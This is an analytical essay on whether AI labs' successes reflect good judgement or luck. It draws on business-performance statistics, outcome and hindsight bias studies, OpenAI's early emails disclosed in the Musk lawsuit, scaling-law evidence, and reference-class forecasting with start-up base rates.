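With data on enough companies over enough years, we can estimate how many records are too good to be luck. In *Good, Great, or Lucky?*, Polson and Scott (2012) collected the annual return on assets (roughly, profit as a share of what a company owns) of 53,038 listed companies in 93 countries from 1966 to 2008. They compared each company's returns with those expected for its industry, size, debt, country and market share, then tested whether the average difference was larger than chance would produce.

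They tested the 37,014 companies that had at least five years of data. If one year's luck says nothing about the next, 1,076 of them had at least a 90% chance of being truly better than their peers. But luck tends to last, since a company that gets a windfall this year may still be benefiting next year. Polson and Scott therefore reduced the number of years they counted for each company:

effective years = actual years × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

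Here φ is the correlation between one year's result and the next. If φ is 0.5, 20 years of results contain about as much information as seven independent years. This correction cut the number of proven outperformers to 262, or 0.7% of the companies tested.

Polson and Scott then looked up the case-study companies from nine well-known business books, including *Good to Great*. Of the 209 in their data, only nine were among the 262. Few of the best performers are widely known, and the top ten included a bulk-mailing firm and the maker of WD-40, a spray lubricant.

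This result is easy to overstate. Some of the 209 companies appeared in the books as bad examples, and several of the books defined success by share prices or growth instead of return on assets. A company that failed the test wasn't necessarily lucky; its record just can't rule out luck. The 9 out of 209 is 4%, about six times the rate among all the companies tested, so the writers' choices were apparently better than random, though famous companies may have longer records, which make skill easier to detect.

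AI labs have much shorter records. Anthropic released its first Claude model in 2023, so it doesn't yet have the five years of commercial results that Polson and Scott required. Even a lab far more skilled than its rivals couldn't have proved that by this method.

### What a second success adds

Repeated success is stronger evidence of good judgement than a single success, because people are less likely to be lucky twice. Suppose that 20% of the people who make a certain kind of bet are good judges, who succeed 30% of the time, and that everyone else succeeds 10% of the time. Out of 100 people making one bet each, we would expect six good judges (30% of 20) and eight others (10% of 80) to succeed. Someone who has succeeded once therefore has a 6/14, or 43%, chance of being a good judge. If the outcomes of separate bets are independent, the same calculation gives a 69% chance for someone who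 has made two bets and succeeded at both.

| Record | Chance of being a good judge |
|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
| One failure | 16% |
| One success | 43% |
| Two independent successes | 69% |
| Three independent successes | 87% |

One success more than doubles the chance that a lab has good judgement, but leaves it below half. One failure barely changes that chance, because even labs with good judgement usually fail at bets this hard.

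The last two rows apply only if each success is a separate test. If the first success made the second certain, the second would add no evidence, and the chance that someone is a good judge would stay at 43%. In an intermediate case, where a first success raises the chance of another to 60% for good judges and 40% for everyone else, the chance that someone with two successes is a good judge is 53%.

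A lab's successive models are usually only partly independent tests of its judgement. The same people often build them with the same methods, and the revenue and reputation from one model help fund the next. If a lab decides once that bigger training runs will give better models, and then releases four bigger models that all do well, it has shown four times that it can carry out the plan, but it chose the direction only once. The later models still carry some information, because success isn't automatic. Meta had plenty of money and earlier Llama models to build on, yet it shelved the largest version of Llama 4.

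Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, show that someone who fails and then succeeds may have better prospects than someone who succeeds twice. This can happen if a first success makes the next one easy for everybody, while a first failure hurts weak competitors more than strong ones. In the example above, suppose that a first success guarantees a second, and that after a failure good judges still succeed 30% of the time but everyone else only 5%. The chance of good judgement is then 54% after a failure followed by a success, compared with 43% after two successes.

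A second success is therefore stronger evidence of judgement if it came in a new direction, with different colleagues and funders. Few people in AI have made a second bet of that kind, and not all of them have succeeded twice. Noam Shazeer helped to invent the transformer and then founded Character.AI, which suggests that skill at research doesn't always carry over to choosing a business.

### The case for skill

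Some fields clearly reward skill despite a great deal of luck. In a pure game of chance, past winnings don't predict future ones. *Beyond Chance* (2015) applied this test to online poker and found that players in the top tenth in one period did better than others in the next. Poker suits this test because the cards are dealt afresh each time and players leave records of thousands of hands. A lab that stays ahead for years may be skilled, but it may also still be benefiting from its first win.

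The best argument for skill in AI starts with OpenAI, which in 2020 had far fewer resources than Google's and Facebook's research labs. Gwern argues in *Is OpenAI OK?* that "taste" set it apart. Its researchers bet heavily on unsupervised learning (training on raw text without human labels) and on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add compute and data. He credits people including Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei. He adds that researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published the first modern paper on scaling laws, and that nearly everyone ignored such results until well after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If the evidence was public and richer rivals didn't act on it, access to money or information can't explain why OpenAI did.

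Gwern writes that OpenAI made its bet "at the moment those suddenly began to work", which could reflect either good taste or lucky timing. He also chose his examples after they had succeeded. Douglas Lenat had just as much conviction about Cyc, and if writing out common sense by hand had produced general intelligence, people would now be praising his taste. A fair test would also have to count the other people who held strong, unpopular views about AI in, say, 2018.

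Gwern's essay offers a partial test because it makes a prediction. He wrote it after Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, when most of the people he had named were gone. If taste belonged to them and not to the company, he reasoned, OpenAI would slowly lose its lead while reporting ever bigger financial numbers, and the best researchers would go to Anthropic or to smaller labs. Anthropic, which Amodei and Kaplan had co-founded, has since moved to the front. This is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, and it involves a new company with new investors. But Gwern already preferred Anthropic's models when he wrote, and he presented OpenAI's decline as one of two possibilities. Anthropic's founders were also still betting on scale, so much of their second success depended on the same idea being right.

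Testing foresight properly means collecting predictions before anyone knows the result. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) did this with 30 US technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The researchers asked 346 managers and three investors with business degrees to predict which projects would raise more. Several AI models each made 870 comparisons, pairing every project with every other in both orders. When the fundraising ended, the researchers compared the predicted rankings with the real one.

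The human rankings correlated with the result at between 0.04 and 0.45, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Several AI models scored above 0.60. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put about 79% of the pairs in the right order. Neither combining forecasters nor combining humans with AI did better.

How much looks like luck depends partly on who is forecasting. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ranks that a forecast accounts for, which is about 20% for the best human result and 55% for the best model. Someone who had seen only the human forecasts might have put the other 80% down to luck, when much of it was foreseeable from the same information. Exactly how much is less certain, because 30 projects is a small sample and the best of many models will usually have been somewhat lucky.

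A fundraising campaign also ends within weeks, and its result measures appeal to backers, not whether the product works. Strategic bets by AI labs take years and depend on what rivals do. Researchers could still run the same kind of test on labs by asking forecasters to rank the labs' announced plans now and comparing those rankings with the outcomes in three years.

### When a long shot is wise

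These calculations treat frequent success as a sign of good judgement, which is reasonable only if successful bets have similar payoffs. Suppose one investor gets back twice the stake on 30% of bets, another gets back 20 times the stake on 10% of bets, and both get nothing back on the rest. The second investor is a much better judge despite failing more often, because each dollar invested returns $2 on average, compared with 60 cents for the first.

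Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor, account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. Backing a company that will probably fail can therefore be a wise decision. But it is wiser for an investor with many bets than for a lab with one. If each bet has a 5% chance of success, an investor who makes 50 independent bets has a 92% chance of at least one win, while a lab that stakes its existence on a single bet has a 95% chance of ruin.

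A large enough prize can also be used to excuse almost any bet. A lab that spends $10 billion in pursuit of $1 trillion needs only a 1% chance of success to break even on average, before counting any harm to other people. Results can rarely show whether the true chance was 2%, which would make the bet a good one, or 0.5%, which would make it a bad one. If 50 labs made such a bet independently, all of them would fail 36% of the time if the chance was 2%, and 78% of the time if it was 0.5%. Outsiders therefore have to examine the reasons the lab had for its estimate when it made the choice.

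## Judging early scaling by what was known at the time

A lab's reasons for a bet seldom become public, but some of OpenAI's did through its dispute with Elon Musk, who co-founded it in 2015 and left in 2018. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission, and years of the founders' private emails became public before the verdict. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026, when the company was worth $852 billion.

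The emails let us check the common claim that OpenAI's success shows scaling early was a wise decision. But anyone who reads them today knows what happened next, and psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome distorts judgement.

### How knowing the result changes judgement

Baron and Hershey had 20 students rate seven matched pairs of medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, the students rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it ended well. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the unsuccessful one higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understated the bias. The students might have rated successful decisions higher because they suspected that the physician knew more than they did, but the bias was still 0.48 points in cases where the patient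 made the decision.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues preregistered their analysis and repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people. Each person read only one ending.

| Who decided | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if it failed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
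| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These are large effects for psychology. Even the 44 people who said the outcome should not count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher when it succeeded, though that is a small group. Most participants said the outcome should count, perhaps because some thought the question was about the outcomes the physician had to weigh beforehand. The study had no group that read the case without an ending, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from praising success and how much from blaming failure.

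*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiments on hindsight bias. In the first experiment, people read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible endings. One group learned nothing about the ending. Four other groups each read that a different ending had happened, so three of the four had false information.

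People who had read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. False endings also raised people's estimates. Those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave them a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who had read no ending. Reading an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 of the experiment's comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

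The ending also changed which facts seemed important. A sentence about British officers learning caution from their defeats mattered much more to people who thought the British had won than to people who thought the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, someone who knows how OpenAI turned out may notice the requests for more computing power in its old emails and skim the passages about robot hands. In Fischhoff's second experiment, people who tried to answer as if they did not know the ending still overestimated what they would have known.

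Attempts to repeat this second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures for the 1975 paper. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failed replication, from 2024, had a design very similar to theirs and may not be independent of it.

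Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average effect (a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations). So hindsight bias is probably real but often modest, while the evidence for outcome bias is stronger. Neither kind of experiment resembles reading about a famous company whose story people have heard for years, so either bias could be larger or smaller in that setting.

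### When the result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey could call their students biased only because they had given the students all the relevant information. But outsiders judging an AI lab can fairly treat a bet's result as a clue to what the lab knew, since its researchers may have seen promising experiments that nobody else has.

For example, imagine that half the labs making a certain bet have strong internal test results and half are guessing. The bet succeeds 40% of the time for the informed labs and 10% of the time for the others. An outsider who learns only that a lab succeeded should put the chance that it was informed at 80%. But if the lab's records later show that it had no such results, that chance falls to zero, and the success is no reason to raise it.

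Psychologists have disagreed about how much an outcome reveals about the quality of a decision. Hershey and Baron (1992) objected that research on judging by outcomes had not shown such judgements to be a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism was a probabilistic version of a well-known fallacy, inferring A from B because "if A, then B" is true. A good result can be valid evidence of a good decision, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often good decisions succeed. If the informed labs succeeded 12% of the time instead of 40%, a success would raise the chance that a lab was informed from 50% to only 55%.

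Before the lawsuit, OpenAI's admirers could therefore fairly treat its success as a sign that its founders had known something. Now that we can read part of what they knew, we can rely less on the result. Reading the founders' reasons before considering the result may also reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which drawing people's attention to a decision-maker's intentions reduced this bias.

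### What the founders were betting on

The claim about OpenAI's wisdom depends on four premises:

1. Scaling, in the form that later succeeded, was the bet OpenAI made.
2. The evidence available at the time supported it.
3. The alternatives looked worse.
4. It caused OpenAI's success.

OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails itself in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because the key ideas were missing. He wrote that top people produce such ideas and that massive computer clusters, though well worth having, "play a less important role".

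By June 2017 he had changed his mind and attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He argued that until recently, a lab with more chips could run more experiments but not much bigger ones, so a university could keep up with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of chips in one experiment. Facebook had trained an image-recognition model on 256 GPUs, the chips most used for neural networks, with almost no loss of efficiency. Google had used about 100 times the usual compute to improve the design of an image classifier, a job that normally took researchers' time.

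In July 2017 Sutskever asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated the cost at no more than $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run it for a year, and warned that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially. This is good evidence of judgement because he changed his view in response to new results and gave reasons that outsiders can check, five years before ChatGPT.

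But he wanted the compute chiefly for game-playing agents and robotics. The projects included a program to play Dota 2, a five-on-five video game, and a robot hand that would solve a Rubik's cube. He expected to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) largely through self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other. Google researchers posted the paper that introduced the transformer on the day of his June email, and neither of these two emails, as published, mentions it.

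Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had similar hopes. In a November 2017 journal entry, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he guessed that the world would look totally different after the robot hand and a win at five-against-five Dota. He estimated that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for 2018 and wrote that extra money would not speed up the work at that point. In January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered with a three-year plan for custom chips, a massive data centre and an excellent software team. He called self-play the "credible path" for the software, and thought it had been validated by Dota and by AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that had beaten the best human Go players.

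Language was still not the priority in December 2018. Sam Altman, a co-founder and soon to be chief executive, sent Musk an update that began with a Dota tournament and robot-hand demonstrations. He then reported fast progress on language and said he hoped OpenAI's models could write short stories and hold a good conversation within a year.

Nine days later Musk put the chance of OpenAI mattering, compared with DeepMind and Google, at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed billions a year. OpenAI's resources did change dramatically. Within seven months it had created a for-profit arm and secured a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Musk was far too certain, but OpenAI's later success doesn't prove that it would have mattered without those changes.

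The game and robot projects reached some of their goals and then ended. In April 2019 OpenAI's program beat the reigning world champions at Dota, in a version limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Outside estimates suggest training the program took roughly 30 times as much compute as training GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced that year. The robot hand solved a Rubik's cube in October 2019, but managed the hardest scrambles only about 20% of the time. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by mid-2021, and one of the team's founders blamed a shortage of training data.

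So the first premise is half true. OpenAI did bet early on compute, but in 2017 and 2018 it expected to use most of that compute on projects it later dropped. The compute was also easier to redirect than the rest of the bet, since a GPU bought for Dota can train a language model. Some of the research was reused too. In 2017 OpenAI researchers developed PPO, a method of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success). They used it for Dota and the robot hand, and later to make their language models follow instructions.

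### Emails chosen by the two sides

These emails are a selected sample. OpenAI published its 2024 collection to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his control, and blacked out some passages. One redaction comes right after Altman's lines about language and covers the start of a paragraph on unsupervised learning, where we would most like to know what he expected. In January 2026 OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking lines from Brockman's journal and published longer extracts, also with cuts, to support its own reading.

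The lawsuit was about control and corporate structure, so neither side chose the emails mainly to make the research plans look good or bad. That makes them better evidence about those plans than a founder's memoir would be. But OpenAI wanted to show that it had needed billions of dollars, which gave it a reason to include messages about compute. The emails were also mostly written for Musk, who paid for much of the work and liked striking demonstrations. He left in February 2018, and the published emails become less frequent just as the language work was becoming important.

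Other evidence shows that OpenAI was already working on language. In April 2017 OpenAI researchers, including Alec Radford and Sutskever, reported that a model trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had learned to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones. In June 2018 OpenAI released the first GPT model. The emails are good evidence that the founders did not present language as the main plan, but they can't show that the founders ignored it.

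There is also a larger selection effect. Musk sued a company that had become extremely valuable. Founders of a lab that failed in 2018 might have written equally thoughtful emails about compute, but those emails are unlikely to come out in a lawsuit.

### Sutskever's forecasts

Sutskever's email of July 2017 contained dated forecasts, which are useful because nobody could adjust them afterwards.

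| Forecast in July 2017 | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) | End of August 2017 | Missed, and still unsolved |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Missed |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed, but AI has done it since |
| AIs consistently win programming competitions | July 2020 | Missed, but AI has reached that level since |
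| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right |
| Hardware for deep learning becomes ten times faster every year | For four to five years | Missed |
| An overnight experiment uses enough compute for a real chance of AGI, given the right algorithm | As early as 2021 | Impossible to score |
| AGI needs less than $10 billion of hardware | No date | Unsettled, but probably too low |

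Only one of the five forecasts due by July 2020 came roughly true, and even that is a generous reading. The best chatbots of early 2020 were fluent for a few exchanges and then often contradicted themselves. Sutskever was also badly wrong about hardware. Tenfold growth every year would have made chips at least 10,000 times faster in four years. Peak speed on the usual arithmetic for neural networks rose about eightfold between Nvidia's V100 in 2017 and its H100 in 2022. Labs got most of their extra compute by buying more chips and running them for longer, which is one reason the compute has cost so much more than he expected. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024.

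All the clear misses were too optimistic. Brockman made the same kind of error in January 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve AI safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. The failure of a confident forecast is some evidence that the confidence was misplaced, though some of these forecasts may have been reasonable given the information available.

The errors don't make the request for GPUs a bad decision, though. The GPUs would have cost at most about $18 million in the first year, and Sutskever could have been wrong about most of his dates and still been right to want much larger experiments. The errors matter more for the larger plan, because an investor asked to commit $10 billion in 2017 based on these forecasts would have had good reason to refuse. In November 2017, Musk told Brockman that potential donors would "run to the hills" when they saw such a figure.

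### The evidence for language models

The evidence that scaling would work for language arrived in stages, and each stage justified a little more confidence. The first GPT model, from June 2018, had 117 million parameters. It learned by predicting the next word in thousands of books, and OpenAI then trained it further for each task. It set records on 9 of the 12 tasks in the study. This was good evidence that learning from raw text was useful, but one model can't show what happens as models grow.

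GPT-2 followed in February 2019. Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of model, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on text from about 8 million web pages. The largest model set records on seven of eight text-prediction tests without training on the tests' own datasets, and it could write a short story that stayed coherent for several paragraphs. So OpenAI had achieved part of what Altman had hoped for in December within two months.

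Its other abilities were still weak. It correctly answered only 4.1% of factual questions in one test, compared with no more than 1% for the smallest version, and it summarised articles barely better than a program that picked three sentences at random. But performance kept rising with size, and even the largest model had not learned all it could from its data. These results justified paying for a model ten or a hundred times larger, but not confidence that such a model would be worth billions of dollars. Microsoft committed its $1 billion before anyone could know whether it would be.

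In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next piece of text, and found that it fell smoothly as they increased the model's size, its data or the compute. For compute, used as efficiently as possible, they found approximately

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

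Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by 11% (a factor of 10^(−0.05), or 0.89), and a thousand times as much reduces it by 29%. The improvements are small relative to the added compute but predictable, and some of the trends in the paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers at Baidu had reported similar patterns in 2017.

A developer who had read this paper could roughly estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it. But the formula could not predict whether a model with lower loss would be able to do arithmetic or write a program. The paper also noted that the trend must stop somewhere, because no model can predict text perfectly. Some of its advice was wrong. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model with four times as many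 parameters trained with the same amount of compute.

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss stayed close to the predicted curve. It could also often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training, which was more useful than the predicted loss alone. In the researchers' tests, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80% of the time, but it did no better than chance on some tests of careful reading.

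After GPT-3, it was reasonable to believe that scaling language models would keep producing useful abilities, though nobody could say which ones or when. Outside estimates put the cost of compute for GPT-3's final training run at around $5 million. OpenAI was therefore able to make a series of growing bets on language instead of staking billions at once, and the results of each bet were a reason to make the next.

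The second premise is therefore true of the later decisions but weaker for the earlier ones. When the founders decided in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars, they had good evidence that larger experiments helped, but little evidence that language was the right use for the compute or that AGI would cost less than $10 billion.

### GPT-4.5 and reasoning models

The bet on language models was very successful for several years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. It reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, so loss was still falling predictably as compute increased.

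GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was its largest model at the time, but its results supported scaling less clearly. It scored 37% on a competition-level maths exam, compared with 9% for the earlier GPT-4o, and made fewer factual errors. But OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, and o3-mini, a much cheaper model, scored 87% on the same exam. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that July.

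OpenAI had trained o3-mini differently. It is a reasoning model, which learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and reported that accuracy rose steadily with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think. This was still scaling, but of training by reinforcement and thinking time rather than model size and the amount of text. Supporters of scaling in 2020 were therefore right if they said that more compute would keep helping, but wrong about the years after 2024 if they said that developers only had to make language models bigger.

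The founders' early enthusiasm for reinforcement learning looks better now than it did in 2021. In his December 2018 email, Altman planned to call one branch of that work complete after the final Dota tournament. Reinforcement learning became central again once researchers could apply it to models that had already learned a great deal from text. None of the plans the founders sent to Musk included that combination.

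By late 2026 the answer also depends on which company's success we mean. OpenAI is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but its revenue growth has stalled while Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 and the scaling-law paper, so its rise counts in favour of scaling, but not of everything else OpenAI did. Anyone who attributed OpenAI's lead to scaling in 2023 would now have to explain how it lost that lead while scaling faster than ever.

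### The alternatives and the cause

In November 2017 the founders compared several options. Brockman, in his journal, ranked a for-profit company with suitable controls first, a well-funded non-profit second, and leaving to start something new third. Musk wanted OpenAI to become part of Tesla, which would have immediately given it a $1 billion budget, but the team did not want to work at Tesla. Every option except leaving was a way to pay for more compute, so the founders were mostly choosing who would control the money.

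The alternative to scaling was to stay small and compete on ideas, as Sutskever's 2016 email might have suggested. By mid-2017 that option looked worse, for the reasons he gave. He also noted that Google Brain had far more GPUs than anyone else and was producing impressive results. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google also had more researchers than almost anyone else.

In 2018, self-play looked at least as promising as language. It had produced AlphaGo and OpenAI's Dota program, which were more impressive than any language model of the time. If OpenAI had put everything into language that year, it would have ignored some of the best evidence available, even though we would now call that decision visionary. More sensibly, it worked on games, robotics and language together, then moved resources to the one that began to improve faster than the others.

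Well-informed outsiders weren't convinced. Sherwood News describes emails from August 2017 to January 2018 in which Microsoft executives were sceptical about giving OpenAI discounts on computing worth hundreds of millions of dollars. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft turned down the deal to supply compute for Dota. Microsoft later changed its mind, and *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) reports that by 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "very, very worried" about rivals' progress in AI. Microsoft had access to excellent advice and a strong interest in being right, so its early doubts suggest that the bet was far from obvious.

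The last premise, that scaling caused OpenAI's success, is partly right. No lab has built a model as capable as GPT-4 without far more compute than OpenAI had in 2017, so scale was very probably necessary. But several other developers built models as large as GPT-3 or larger without comparable success. Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model with 530 billion parameters in October 2021, Google one with 540 billion in April 2022, and Meta one with 175 billion a month later. All three came before ChatGPT, and few people outside the field remember them.

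OpenAI had also taught its models to do what users asked. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. It used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which it released to the public on a free website. Google had a capable chatbot by then but had chosen not to release it widely.

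## Choosing what to compare an AI lab with

The emails from the Musk case show how OpenAI's founders reasoned about their own plan. They contain little about how often similar plans had worked for others, which anyone could have looked into in 2017. Outsiders need both to judge the decision, because a well-argued plan is less reassuring if most of the companies that went bankrupt also had one.

### The outside view

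In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a high-school course in Israel on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone on the team to write down how long a complete draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. Nobody acted on this, and the team finished about eight years later. The story comes from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) and is quoted at length in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*.

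The expert already knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate of no more than 30 months. He took what Kahneman and Lovallo call the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the plan. Taking the outside view means ignoring those details and forecasting from how similar cases turned out. The similar cases are the reference class, and the share of them with a given outcome is that outcome's base rate. In the expert's reference class, the base rate of giving up was 40%.

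Kahneman and Lovallo argue that decision-makers strongly tend to treat their problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. A founder who is sure that no earlier company resembles theirs may be right, but most founders probably feel that way.

### Reference-class forecasting

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for large building projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

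1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Find out how those projects turned out, including how widely the results varied.
3. Place the new project within that range of results. Forecasters should treat it as better than its class only if they have evidence that it is.

Edinburgh used this method when it planned to extend its tram line to Newhaven. Oxford Global Project's *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project* started with 152 light-rail projects from around the world. Extensions had smaller overruns than new lines, so the forecasters kept only the 89 extensions. Half of those had cost at least 17% more than planned, and a fifth had cost at least 57% more. The forecasters put the chance of exceeding the budget at 39%, because that was the share of extensions that had overrun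 by more than the 26% Edinburgh had set aside as a reserve.

They also forecast that the work would finish on 4 July 2023 if the delay matched the middle of the class. City of Edinburgh Council's *Edinburgh Tram York Place to Newhaven Project Delivery* (2024) reports that the line opened in June 2023. That is impressively close, especially given the pandemic, but one good forecast may be luck. In April 2024 it was still unclear whether the project had kept to its budget of £207.3 million, because the council had not settled the final account for the main contract.

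*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), a study of 107 major projects, provides better evidence. The British government made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003, and the average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Projects didn't necessarily become cheaper, because a larger initial budget also reduces the overrun. Suppose a project with a £100 million budget costs £138 million. If planners had added 32% to the budget at the start, as Flyvbjerg advises for roads when the government will accept a 20% risk of overrun, the same final cost would have been an overrun of about 5%. A realistic budget is still useful because it lets a government turn down a project that isn't worth its true cost.

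### The reference class problem

The Edinburgh forecast depended heavily on leaving out new lines. In the British transport department's general class for rail projects, which Flyvbjerg helped to compile, half the projects had overrun by more than 40%. Edinburgh's reserve of 26% would probably have been too small by that standard, though it was probably enough compared with extensions alone. The difference in cost overruns between extensions and new lines was only just statistically significant by the usual threshold. Another possible comparison was the city's own first tram line. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* reports that it had a budget of £545 million and cost about £835.7 million, for a shorter route than planned.

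Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that we can classify any event in various ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. Nothing about the event determines which class we should use. For example, the Newhaven extension was equally a rail project, a tram extension and an Edinburgh tram project.

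Hájek argues that this problem affects versions of all the main theories of probability, though many philosophers thought it affected only frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens in a class. He includes subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. An investor who calls 10% a personal estimate still had to decide which past cases should influence it. Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as relative to some condition, such as "given that this is a tram extension", but he concedes that this leaves the practical question of which condition to rely on.

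Statistics can help with choosing a comparison class when there are plenty of cases. A University of Kent blog describes a proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng that courts choose between classes with a standard formula, which scores a classification higher for fitting the data and lower for complexity. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that such tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million drivers can check which groupings predict accidents, but there are only a handful of leading AI labs, and most of their bets are still undecided.

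### Start-ups

OpenAI and Anthropic are both young companies that depended on outside investors, so start-ups are the obvious comparison, and also the best documented one. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, examined every US start-up that received its first venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, and the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the returns.

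Even within this class, the base rate depends on what counts as success. *The Median VC Fund Should Not Be Expected to Beat the S&P* (Walker, 2025) looks at whether young companies raise another round of funding, while *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports the returns on individual investments. The CFA Institute (2026) describes a hypothetical portfolio designed to match the research.

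| What counts as success | Share that succeed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the next round of funding | 40–45% | Walker |
| Not ending at a loss | About 45% | Kerr and colleagues |
| Returning more than 5 times the investment | 6% | Kerr and colleagues |
| Returning at least 10 times the investment | Under 4% | Levine |
| Returning 50 times the investment | 1% | CFA Institute |

Quiet failures affect these figures too. Many of the companies in the study by Kerr and colleagues were sold for an undisclosed price. The researchers suspected that most of these sales were fire sales but assumed that investors got back one and a half times their money, so the true share of losses is probably above 55%.

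The comparison with start-ups works best for a lab's early years. Venture capital depends on cheap tests, as Kerr and colleagues show with an example. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. If a test has a 10% chance of a good result, and a good result raises the project's chance of success to 10%, the project is then worth $890 on average after its cost. It therefore makes sense to pay up to $89 for the test. Sutskever's request for $18 million of GPUs was roughly this kind of bet.

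Anthropic's $630 billion of compute contracts are very different from a typical start-up's commitments. Investors who once put a lot of money into solar power and biofuel start-ups learned that such companies have to build large, expensive plants before anyone knows whether the technology will be profitable. Most of those investors have since avoided such companies, so the usual start-up statistics include few of them. An AI lab that has to build data centres years ahead of demand may now have more in common with a solar manufacturer than with a typical software start-up.

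### State programmes and corporate labs

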